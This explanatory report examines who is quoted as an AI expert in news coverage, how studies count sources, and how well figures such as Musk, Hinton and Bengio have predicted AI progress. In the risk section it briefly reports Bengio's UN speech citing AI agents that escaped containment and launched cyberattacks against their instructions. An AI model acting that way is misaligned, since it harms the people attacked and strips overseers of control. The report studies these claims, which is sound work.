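# Who Is Quoted as an AI Expert, and How Accurate Their Public Predictions Have Been

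## What counts as an expert, a quotation and a prediction

Few reporters can judge for themselves what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do in three years, so their coverage depends a good deal on people who seem to know, including the heads of the companies that build the systems, the scientists who study them, and critics of both. Many of their answers are predictions, which reach the public and lawmakers with little record of how the same people's earlier predictions turned out. Checking that record requires care with the words "expert", "quotation" and "prediction", because each can mean more than one thing.

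Elon Musk's statements about superhuman AI show the difficulty. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI. In an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he guessed that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote on the social network X that by the end of 2027 AI would reach "a superhuman level" at "anything digital", which excluded only work that involves "shaping atoms". In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, counts the first statement as a failure and the second as the same prediction with a later date.

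That is mostly fair, though the two statements differ. The first compares AI with one person at a time and leaves "smarter" undefined. The second covers every task a person can do on a computer but excludes physical work. Musk hedged in 2024, with "my guess" and "probably", but not in 2026. Both times, the deadline was about a year and a half away.

### Whom journalists quote, and as what

*News Sources*, an introductory journalism text, defines a source as "any person, organization, document, or object that provides information to journalists". This report is about who speaks publicly about AI's future, so here a source is a person whom a news story quotes or paraphrases.

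People appear in the news in different roles. A journalist may consult a climate scientist for knowledge the journalist lacks. A journalist may also quote an agency head accused of corruption, because that person is the subject of the story and deserves a chance to respond, but readers don't take the denial as expert testimony.

Musk fills both roles at once. In *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, Morris (2024) notes that Musk was then trying to persuade investors to put billions into xAI, at a valuation of up to $18 billion. In that context, the remark is business news about an AI company's owner saying that AI is about to get very good. A reader who concludes from it that AI will pass human intelligence in 2025 is treating it as expert information, and the printed quotation doesn't show which reading is right. The setting was also a business one, since Tangen's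 fund holds shares in his guests' companies. Fortune (2024) reports that he opens each podcast episode by stating the size of the stake.

The shift from one role to the other predates the AI boom. *The News Shapers* (Soley, 1992) examined the evening newscasts of three American television networks in 1987 and 1988 and found that reporters went to a small circle of people for background and for predictions about unfolding stories. The networks presented them as detached experts, but many were former officials with long partisan histories. Soley charges that most had no better credentials than the millions of people whom reporters never called.

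### What a quotation preserves

Words in quotation marks may differ from what the speaker said, although the marks suggest an exact record. Haapanen (2020), in *Modelling Quoting in Newswriting*, followed Finnish and Swiss journalists as they made news items. In his account, journalists choose a topic, decide which groups in society have a stake in it, pick a person to represent each group, and then put that person's view into words. They cut statements out of the interview, place them where they fit the story and adjust the wording. In one Swiss television item about a smoking ban, sound bites from five people filled 62 of the 128 seconds, and the reporter's narration mostly linked them.

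Small changes in wording can alter a prediction. Marcus prints a longer transcript of the 2024 interview, in which Musk says that the "total amount of sort of sentient compute" of AI "will probably exceed all humans in 5 years". Morris paraphrases this as AI being smarter than every human on earth within five years, which drops the "probably" and turns a claim about total computing into one about intelligence. The headline of Morris's article goes further than the body, changing "any one human" to "humans" and also omitting "probably". Another report of the interview, by HeraldLIVE (2024), quotes Musk giving a looser deadline for AI smarter than the smartest human: "probably next year, within two years". Anyone checking the prediction has to choose between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2026 as the deadline, and should work from the recording rather than the headline.

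### Kinds of expertise

In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) studied whom ten German newspapers and magazines quoted about chatbots and similar systems between November 2022 and April 2024. They had to decide what sort of expert, if any, each speaker was.

A broad definition counts anyone whom a journalist consults on AI as an expert "by designation". A narrower one requires knowledge of AI in particular, which excludes many speakers. A comedian who uses ChatGPT to write jokes has experience of AI but no expertise in it, and the same is true of a scientist in another field who uses it to draft papers. Politicians form a separate group. When a newspaper calls any of these people an expert, the reader learns only that a journalist consulted them.

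Lüders and colleagues apply a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans to the remaining speakers. Contributory experts can do the work of a field, while interactional experts cannot but have spent enough time around it to discuss it competently with those who can.

Contributory expertise can be performative or epistemic, a distinction that goes back to Weinstein's 1993 article *What is an expert?*. Performative expertise is the capacity to perform a skill well, which for AI means building working systems. Lüders and colleagues give the example of Blake Lemoine, a software engineer formerly on the Google team that developed the language model LaMDA. Epistemic expertise is the capacity to give strong justifications for claims in a field, which for AI requires scientific knowledge of how the systems work and where they fail. Their example is Kristian Kersting, a professor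 of AI and machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt. A person can have performative expertise without epistemic expertise, for example if they can build a working application but can't explain why it works.

Interactional experts include people with moral expertise, meaning informed judgment of the technology's ethics and consequences. Examples are Alena Buyx, a member of the German Ethics Council, and Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, an earlier version of the study by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, used the word "moral". The published version uses "evaluating" to include legal scholars, psychologists and others who assess AI's effects without making ethical judgments. The older word is fine as long as it covers this wider group. Philosophers still dispute whether anybody can be an authority on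 moral questions, and the study leaves that open. The study also includes specialist reporters who digest other experts' work, such as the *Financial Times* columnist John Thornhill.

The scheme fits chief executives poorly. Lüders and colleagues give the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom a Berlin newspaper quoted as calling ChatGPT "incredibly limited, but good enough at some things" to mislead people about its greatness. The coder first confirms that the remark concerns language models, then looks for the label "expert" in the article. If the label is absent, the coder checks whether Altman only passes on company secrets, which would rule him out. He does not, and since OpenAI develops AI, the coder records expertise in developing AI without considering whether Altman can build a model himself. Had his position been less clear, the coder would have classified him by the remark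 itself, which the researchers think would probably have been coded as "other". A "performative expert" in this data may therefore be someone with engineering skill or someone who runs a company that employs engineers. The two coders' agreement on expert status also fell below the customary threshold, and Lüders and colleagues call conclusions from it tentative.

### Why skill in building AI is not skill in forecasting it

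None of these kinds of expertise includes knowing what will happen next. Building a system shows that a person understands what works today, but forecasting means estimating how fast a whole field will move, which depends on money, chips, rivals' choices and discoveries nobody has made yet.

*Expertise and Cognition*, an essay on the philosophy of expertise, cites psychological research that casts doubt on the split between knowing and doing. On this view, long, specialised practice explains both. That would blur the typology's line between Lemoine and Kersting, but it would also strengthen the point above, because it implies that people get good at what they practise. A programmer learns within minutes whether a program runs, whereas someone who predicts human-level AI in ten years gets feedback only once, at the end of that time.

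AI researchers have raised the same doubt about themselves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of the field, questions whether AI experts can foresee AI progress, citing a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It also gives two reasons for hope: long-run progress in areas such as computer hardware has been remarkably regular, even though single breakthroughs are hard to foresee, and the average of many people's guesses is usually more accurate than one guess picked at random. A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), says its participants do not, as far as the organisers know, have "any unusual skill at forecasting in general". But it describes them as among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they know the technology and have watched it advance.

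That judgment seems right. Knowledge of AI helps in making a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is reliable. The biggest question is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Forecasters' reliability on that question can't be established yet because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts it, experts "necessarily lack track records on AGI prediction specifically".

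### Predictions, promises, warnings and hopes

A prediction is a statement about the future that specifies an outcome. It can be scored only if it also has a date. Many statements that people call predictions about AI lack an outcome or a date.

A promise concerns something the speaker can largely bring about. In the April 2024 interview, for example, Musk also expected xAI to finish training the next version of its chatbot, Grok, by May. When a company misses a date like that, the likely cause is its planning or its supply of chips, so the miss is weak evidence of how well the speaker understands where AI in general is heading.

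A warning names a bad outcome so that people will prevent it. Altman has said that AI could "go quite wrong" and do "significant harm to the world", a statement with no date or probability. A decade without such harm would not prove him wrong, since people might have prevented it by heeding the warning, and it would not prove him right either. Warnings are therefore a poor measure of anyone's accuracy.

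A statement of risk gives the probability of a harm, such as a one in ten chance of catastrophe by some year. It is more exact than a warning, but one outcome cannot refute it, because a one in ten chance is consistent with the catastrophe happening or not happening. Testing such estimates with calibration or the Brier score requires many predictions from the same person. The estimates can also be unreliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked.

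Other remarks express hopes or visions, and they should not be included in anyone's accuracy score because no event could count against them. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has called AI "more profound than electricity or fire". The earlier version of the Lüders study notes that this can be read as a promise of a better future or as a warning to take AI seriously. Musk has said that AI will be "either the best or worst thing to happen to humanity", which allows for nearly any important outcome.

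A sales claim can take any of these forms, because it is defined by the speaker's interest in being believed. Morris writes that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell. Marcus goes further, saying that the errors are always in the direction that raises Musk's share price, and faults reporters for not asking about the motive. The charge is plausible, but motive alone does not make a statement false or even insincere. Musk signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to advanced AI development and has long voiced fear of the technology. Someone can sell AI, fear it and sincerely expect it soon. A selling motive should still produce misses that nearly all fall on the same side, and a scorer can check for this without knowing what the speaker believed.

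### What makes a prediction checkable

Resolution criteria are the rule, agreed in advance, for deciding whether a prediction came true. Musk's 2024 statement had none, since nobody had said which test would show that an AI was smarter than a person, or who would judge. The 2026 statement is a little easier to test. The Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) repeats a summary circulating on X, according to which Musk named coding, legal work, accounting and customer support among the fields. One could test AI against professionals in each. But "superhuman" might mean better than the average accountant or better than the best one, and if "anything" is taken literally, a single counterexample would make the prediction false. A bet would have forced both sides to write the criteria down. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet on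 both occasions and got no reply.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. Timelines can move earlier as well as later. Before the 2024 interview, Musk's date for "full" AGI was 2029. Mehta (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* that by September 2026 Musk was giving the end of 2027 or 2028 as the date when AI would outdo people in all fields, a looser deadline than the one in the X post less than a month earlier.

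Two people's timelines can be compared only if they mean the same thing by AGI, and often they do not. In the 2024 interview, Musk used the term to mean AI smarter than the smartest human. That is a much higher bar than matching an ordinary person in every area, so one speaker could announce AGI years before another even if they agree on the facts.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Superforecasters usually have no special knowledge of AI, while AI researchers generally know the field but have little practice at prediction.

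## Four views on whom to believe about the future of AI

Few people have both deep knowledge of AI and long practice at forecasting, so readers who see a prediction in the news need some other reason to believe the speaker. People who argue about this tend to take one of four positions, though several hold more than one. Some look at what the speaker stands to gain. Others point out that company staff see new systems before anyone else does. A third group trusts only people whose past predictions have been scored. Finally, scientists who warn about AI often say their critics have mistaken a description of a risk for a prediction of a date.

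### Industry leads the coverage, so the public hears interested optimism

This case starts with evidence that the news relies heavily on industry sources. Hanna Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, studied New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that about two-thirds of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Rasmus Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a 2018 study of the British press by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which he directed. In that study, industry sources outnumbered academic ones by almost two to one.

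The next premise is that these speakers gain when people believe them. A company that wants investors, customers or lenient regulators does better if the public thinks its products are powerful and about to improve. Gary Marcus, for example, says that Musk's errors always favour Musk's share price.

The last premise is that reporters don't correct for industry's financial interest. Nielsen concludes from the research that reporters often take industry's claims at face value, including claims about what AI might do in the future. Barakat adds that when Times reporters quoted academics and civil society groups, they typically cast them as sceptics, whatever they said. If all this is right, the public's picture of AI comes largely from people who profit from it, and Barakat argues that this picture affects which policies lawmakers consider.

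Decent evidence supports the claim about tone. Nielsen cites a review of 30 published studies, in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found that coverage of AI was largely positive and framed in economic terms. But he also reports the opposite complaint from the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented what she calls an "AI panic", in which journalists put possible human extinction ahead of present harms such as discrimination.

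The premise about gain is weaker than it looks because "optimism" covers both the claim that AI will be powerful soon and the claim that it will turn out well. A stake in an AI company could push a speaker towards both claims, or towards the first while the speaker plays up the danger. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has suggested that some talk of AI doom serves to drum up business for the cybersecurity industry. Huang sells the chips that AI companies depend on, so he has an interest in keeping people calm about AI.

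Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic shortly before its stock market listing. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, he wrote on X that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies choose careful words in the media to sound reasonable, while he heard the same people express fear in private. According to Fortune, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, said when he left Google in 2023 that he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without being restricted by his ties to the company. Coxon's post is one person's account and Hinton's departure involves one employer, but both suggest that a company's interest could make its staff sound more confident about the speed of AI progress and less worried about its dangers than they are.

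Someone with every reason to exaggerate can still turn out to be right, which is where the defenders of company insiders come in.

### Company insiders have been closest to the truth

Companies train and test their models before releasing them, so for weeks or months their staff know things that outsiders can't. Even people who distrust the companies' motives give this some weight. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio complains at length about the tech lobby, but one of his reasons for acting early is that "credible voices from inside the frontier AI labs" say AGI could be only a few years away.

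Access matters only if it leads to better predictions. Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that company leaders' predictions have been better. He compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress, up to October 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18 months.

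The other argument for this view is that people who dismissed the optimists did worse. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that AI would succeed on open problems in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of such problems by October 2026. On this view, the sensible response to a company leader's prediction is to accept it but expect it to come true later than the leader says.

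Todd's results deserve to be taken seriously, partly because he also criticizes his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype, but he now thinks he was too cautious.

But after 18 months of unusually fast progress, anyone who always predicts fast progress would look accurate, whether or not they had seen anything inside a lab. Todd says he missed early on because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he aimed between the old pace and the new one. Insiders may therefore forecast better than others, or they may say "soon" in every period and have been lucky in this one. It would take a slow period to tell which is true.

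The rule of thumb is also generous. Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would outsmart any one human had a deadline about 20 months away. Tripling that, as Todd's rule allows for a six-month claim, would give Musk until the spring of 2029. Todd doesn't apply the rule to Musk, and a rule that fits short forecasts may not fit long ones. But the example shows that a forecaster's record can depend heavily on whether late predictions count as wrong.

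Finally, most of the comparison concerns test scores, company revenue and mathematics. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. An executive could predict the next model almost correctly and still be badly wrong about jobs.

### Only a scored record earns trust

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the long-term study in which political experts predicted poorly, is the best-known source of this position. He co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments.

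The reasoning is that people become prominent by building companies, winning prizes or writing papers that other scientists cite. In CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), the reporter, Shaun Raviv, introduces Bengio as the most cited scientist alive and one of the three "godfathers" of AI. These credentials are excellent reasons to ask him how neural networks work, but they don't show how often his predictions come true.

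Tetlock's results suggest that good researchers are not usually good forecasters, and that fame is therefore a poor stand-in for forecasting skill. The remaining option is to score all of a person's predictions against what happened. Someone with no such record may still be right, but an outsider can't know that in advance.

The Forecasting Research Institute applied this approach to AI in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Unlike people giving interviews, participants had to answer set questions. This can produce well-defined predictions, but nobody can score a forecast about human extinction for a long time, if ever.

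Short-term forecasts can be checked sooner. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the forecasts in a survey with AI's results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Readers can learn from both comparisons without knowing who the forecasters were.

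Todd's comparison is awkward for this position because the people with the best scored records did worst on AI. Superforecasters earned those records mostly on geopolitical questions, and their skill seems to have carried over poorly to a field that was speeding up. Tetlock's allies can reply that Todd found this out by scoring forecasts, which is what they recommend. That is a good reply, but it implies that a record counts only for the kind of question on which the forecaster earned it. No one has a record on AGI, so readers who gave weight only to people with proven accuracy on that question would have nobody to listen to.

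### A warning is a statement of risk, so a missed date does not refute it

In September 2026 Huang told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton had estimated a 10% to 20% risk that AI will destroy humanity within the next few decades. Hinton replied in the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If you learned that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the exchange.

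In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that high-stakes uncertainty about AI warrants caution and research, even if we can't say when artificial superintelligence will arrive. He starts from the premise that humanity will develop it sooner or later, because nothing in principle prevents it. He argues that we can't be confident it is more than a decade away, and thinks a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years. Given the stakes, he adds, we also can't be confident that humanity would survive for long afterwards.

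Bengio adds a premise about time. Laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to put in place, so a government that waits for a reliable date will start too late. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from 2023, compares this with pandemics, for which governments prepare without knowing when the next one will come. He also suggests a way to build up a risk estimate from parts, by asking experts for four probabilities:

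- PA is the chance that within ten years we will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- PB is the chance, given A, that someone deliberately gives such a system a catastrophic goal.
- PC is the chance, given A, that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend.
- PD is the chance that existing defences protect us anyway.

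The risk is then roughly PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the risk is 6%. Raising the last value to 0.95 lowers the risk to 1.5%, so two people who agree about everything except defences can reach very different estimates. Bengio's estimate is also conditional on society making no relevant change to its rules. If governments act and no catastrophe follows, that does not show the estimate was wrong.

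One good outcome would not refute the argument, because it is a claim about risk. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 33% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, so by his estimate things will probably go well.

Huang's better objection is that the 10% is "not grounded on science". Hinton partly agrees. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that such estimates amount to a "wild guess", and Fortune quotes him as saying of the world ten years from now, "We have no idea what's going to happen." The bus comparison is weaker if the 10% is a guess, because a passenger who doesn't know the odds might reasonably get on.

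Bengio replies that experts' intuitions still carry some information, as economists' long-range forecasts do, though they can't settle policy alone. He also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite possible loss justifies acting on any probability, however tiny. In the survey he cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, which isn't tiny. But college graduates' estimates of this risk varied widely with the wording of the question, and if experts' answers are even a fraction as unstable, the 5% figure is unreliable. Chappell's version of the argument is stronger because it requires only that nobody can rule the danger out.

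In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio relied on events instead of estimates. He pointed to AI agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks contrary to their instructions, and to AI companies' own admission that their products pose catastrophic risks.

People who warn about AI do sometimes give dates. Hinton said in November 2026 that AI could trigger a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems, according to Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*. In 2023 Bengio gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. Both predictions have deadlines and can be checked, although Hinton's "could" makes his harder to score. Hinton also told the Guardian that people used to dismiss rogue AI agents that talk to each other as science fiction,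 "And it's all happened." He was claiming to have been right, and anyone who takes credit for warnings that came true should also be judged on those that didn't.

### Where the views fit together

Bengio holds parts of three of these positions. He warns of a risk without saying when it might occur, accuses people with a financial interest of blocking regulation, and believes lab insiders when they say AGI may be close. These views are consistent because an insider can be well informed about how fast AI is improving and still have a motive to play down the risks.

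Todd's findings are also more compatible with suspicion of company leaders than they first appear. He found that the leaders' predictions were slightly too early, as one would expect from people who know a lot and have something to sell. Marcus and Todd could agree on the direction of the error and still disagree about its size. Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute both judge people by comparing their forecasts with outcomes.

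A real conflict appears when the answers have to guide a decision. If a company leader and a panel of superforecasters give different dates for the same event, Todd's findings favour the company leader and Tetlock's principle favours the panel, at least until someone scores both on AI questions. A lawmaker who demands a scored record before acting would ignore Hinton, while Bengio would have the same lawmaker act now. Much of the quarrel comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer:

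1. Whom do journalists quote about AI? The complaint about interested optimism needs company people to dominate the coverage, and to appear as experts on the future as well as the subjects of business stories.
2. Does a stake in the outcome bend a speaker's forecasts, and which way? Marcus sees inflated promises, whereas Coxon describes colleagues who hide their fear.
3. Does late count as wrong? Todd's praise for company leaders depends on being lenient here, and so does any defence of a warning that came with a date.
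4. Do prominent people predict better than others? If they do, fame is a usable shortcut, and Tetlock's demand for scored records loses much of its urgency.
5. Do quotations change what the public and lawmakers believe? Barakat assumes that they do. So does Huang, who told Klein that predictions of doom could scare young people away from college.

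## Who is quoted in news coverage of AI

Several research teams have counted sources to check whether people from companies dominate news coverage of AI, but they have counted different things. Some count the people journalists quote. Others count every appearance of a name, or the number of articles with at least one source of a given kind.

The choice of what to count can decide the result. An article might quote a chief executive and two professors, naming the executive eight times and each professor once. Professors lead two to one in a count of people quoted, but the executive leads eight to two in a count of name mentions. In a count of articles that quote each group, business and academia tie.

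### Chief executives in the first half of 2026

The newest count is *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), from CARMA, a company that sells media measurement. It covers 6,006 articles that 500 leading outlets in 45 markets published between January and June 2026. Chief executives made up 30% of the commentators, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22% and academics 14%. Non-governmental organisations and think tanks together made up 3%, online creators 3%, journalists 2% and trade unions 1%.

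The summary at the front says that chief executives accounted for "almost half of all commentator voices", but in the chart they fall well short of half, and all executives together make up 55%. The chart is the safer source, since its eight shares add up to 100%. CARMA also has an interest in the matter, because the same document advises companies to prepare their chief executives for AI's "reputational challenges", and that advice is easier to sell if chief executives seem to dominate the news.

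Sanchis also ranks individuals as "leading voices", giving Musk 30%, Altman 28%, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 17%, and Huang 10%. The ranking contains only ten people, all chief executives, and their shares add up to 100%, so Musk has 30% of the attention that went to those ten, not 30% of all comment on AI. If the two charts count the same thing, and if the ten supplied every comment by a chief executive, Musk's share of all commentators would be about 9%. The real figure is probably lower, because the coverage also includes companies such as HSBC and Barclays, whose heads are not on the list. Because the ranking leaves out everyone who doesn't run a company, it also can't show whether Hinton or Bengio got more attention than Tim Cook of Apple, who has 2%.

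Many of these appearances are in news about the executives' own businesses. Layoffs were the context for 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI, and more than half of those articles were negative in tone. Amodei's rise also came from news about his company. Anthropic's share of attention to AI companies grew from 4% in 2025 to 17% after public disputes with the US government over export controls and the military use of AI. Reporters covering such disputes need to quote him, whatever they think of his views on the future.

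### Newspapers after ChatGPT

The German study is the most transparent of the counts. Lüders and colleagues started with 905 articles from their ten newspapers and magazines. Software picked out 10,422 candidate names, and a human coder then identified the people whom the articles quoted or paraphrased. The study includes only those who said at least one thing about language models, which left 1,247 speakers in 689 articles, or about two per article. A person quoted in three articles counts three times.

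Of the 1,247 speakers counted, 375 (30.07%) came from business and 372 (29.83%) from science. Another 12% came from politics, and a little under 6% each from education and culture. The coverage drew on many different people. Musk accounted for 33 of the 1,247 and Altman for 32, and 83% of the individuals appeared in only one article.

Among the 730 speakers who showed some expertise in the technology, business and science were no longer balanced. About 41% had performative expertise, 25% had moral expertise and about 20% had epistemic expertise. Roughly four in five of the performative experts came from AI or software companies, and nearly all the epistemic experts were scientists. The experts quoted in German newspapers were therefore about twice as likely to have expertise in building language models as in studying how they work. These figures are tentative because the coding of expertise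 is tentative.

Only 147 of the 372 scientists spoke as experts on how the systems work, and another 92 spoke as judges of their consequences. Between July and September 2023, about half of the business speakers appeared as users of the technology or as people affected by it. A shop owner who writes advertisements with ChatGPT, for example, counts as business in the first tally but not as an AI expert in the second, which records speakers' roles.

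The New York Times looks far more lopsided. Barakat found that 67% of the people quoted came from commercial technology, with the other 33% spread across government, universities, civil society and everyone else. People from those companies also made up 61% of the people mentioned, against 3.5% for civil society organisations. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, so the size of the sample is unclear. The sample also included stories that are only loosely about AI, such as a report on a lawsuit that Musk's company X brought against a group that studies online hate. A company's representatives are bound to appear in a story about its own lawsuit, so their presence is little evidence of whom the paper trusts to explain AI.

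Counts of names also don't separate people who are quoted from people who are only mentioned. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, ran name-recognition software over 3,560 articles published by 13 Brazilian outlets between July 2023 and February 2024. Of the 20 most frequent names of any kind, including companies, products and countries, 15 have ties to big technology companies. Only two are people, Altman with 1,070 mentions and Musk with 798. Part of Altman's lead comes from coverage of OpenAI dismissing and then reinstating him in November 2023, which the software grouped as a separate topic with 143 articles. He was the subject of those articles, but the software could not detect whether any of them quoted him.

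### Before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted how many of 208 articles on AI used each kind of source. The articles appeared in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Someone currently tied to a company was a source in 155 articles (75%), and an expert, programmer or researcher with no company tie was a source in 134 (64%). Government sources and politicians appeared in 35, former company employees in 32 and activists in 8. Company people appeared in only a few more articles than outside experts, but these counts don't show how many people of each kind an article quoted or how much space they got.

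Vicsek and colleagues also sorted the articles by whether the sources had a stake in the AI product under discussion. This is a better test of interest than an employer's name, because a university researcher describing a system built in their own laboratory also wants it to look good. They counted such researchers as invested. In 52 articles every source was invested, and in 115 invested sources appeared alongside others. The remaining 41 quoted only people without a stake, or nobody. Benefits outweighed costs in 71% of the articles where every source was invested and in 12% of those with no invested sources.

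The sources may not have caused all of that difference, because reporters also choose sources to suit the story they set out to write, calling a product's makers if the story is about its promise and somebody else if it is about harm. About a fifth of the articles that quoted only invested people still stressed costs, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves. Journalists at the New York Times did this much more often than those at the Wall Street Journal.

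The best-known count is an older one that Nielsen cites, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which examined eight months of reporting in six British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, industry sources were the basis for 33% of articles and outnumbered government sources six to one. Nielsen later described the 33% as a share of unique sources, not articles. His version fits better with the study's summary, according to which "a plurality of sources" came from industry.

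Industry was the largest group of sources in the British press, at 33%. That was nearly twice the academic share and six times the government share, which puts academics at about 17% and government at between 5% and 6%. More than 40% of the sources must have come from somewhere else. The study's title is based more on its finding that nearly 60% of the articles centred on new industry products, including smartphones and running shoes, and on industry announcements and initiatives. Musk's name came up in 12% of the articles.

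In Canada, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues (2023), in *Entraîner l'actualité*, ran name-recognition software over 7,244 articles from five publications, dating from 2012 to 2021, and interviewed 14 journalists. Other writers most often repeat a result from a shorter article, *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), which reports that Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders appeared more often. The most-cited critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, and no critical AI researcher appeared more than 40 times.

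Bengio's 344 articles are less than 5% of the total. The total is somewhat inflated because the search also picked up the Toronto Star's computer-written reports of junior hockey games, each of which carried a note saying that an AI tool had produced it. The counts are also based on mentions of names, so a passing reference to Bengio's institute could count the same as a long interview.

The label "critical" is also out of date. Dandurand and colleagues class Bengio with the experts who promote AI, which was fair for most of that decade. But in 2023 he signed the same open letter as Musk, and he now warns about the technology. The Canadian figures show that reporters kept returning to the same computer scientist, but not that such repetition always favours optimism, since he later changed his message.

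### Why the German result differs

The table sets out the counts that allow some comparison between company people and academics.

| Source | Coverage | What it counted | Company people | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchis | 500 outlets, January to June 2026 | Commentators | 55% (30% chief executives, 25% other senior executives) | 14% |
| Barakat | New York Times, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% (commercial technology only) | No separate figure |
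| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, November 2022 to April 2024 | People quoted about language models | 30% | 30% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US dailies, July 2021 to June 2022 | Articles with at least one such source | 75% | 64% (all experts outside companies) |
| Brennen and colleagues | Six UK outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Unique sources | 33% | About 17% |

Lüders and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the idea that business dominates the debate, but their figure for business, 30%, is close to the British figure of 33%. The share of scientists differs much more, at nearly double the British one. A good explanation therefore has to account for the many scientists in the German press as well as the gap with the New York Times.

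The topics covered explain some of the difference between the samples. The German sample covers only AI that writes text, and excludes articles solely about robots, image generators, or industrial and medical AI. Chatbots caused immediate trouble for schools and universities, so academics could comment on them even without knowing how the systems worked. The British sample included any product marketed as using AI, and a reporter writing about a running shoe has more reason to quote the shoe company than a professor.

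Another reason is that the German count includes only speakers who said something about language models. This excludes some people who are quoted because the story is about them, such as a chief executive who talks only about quarterly results, a lawsuit or a boardroom quarrel. Barakat describes no such rule, and a newspaper that reports heavily on technology companies as businesses will quote many such people. The German count still includes some of them, such as an executive who defends a product in a story about its failures.

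Where an outlet is based may also affect whom it quotes. Four of the ten German titles are regional, and a reporter in Nuremberg or Stuttgart can probably reach a professor at a nearby university more easily than an executive in California. The New York Times covers companies that are mostly based in the United States. Canadian newspapers show a similar pattern. Dandurand and colleagues found that the English-language press favoured Hinton, whose research institute is in Toronto, while the French-language press favoured Bengio, who is based in Montreal.

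The figures also depend on what is measured. The German count gives every speaker in an article the same weight, so a long interview with Altman counts the same as one sentence from a linguist. It also leaves out people who are mentioned but not quoted. Musk spoke in about 5% of the German articles with a speaker and was named in 12% of the British ones, and most of that gap could come from counting quotes in one case and mentions in the other.

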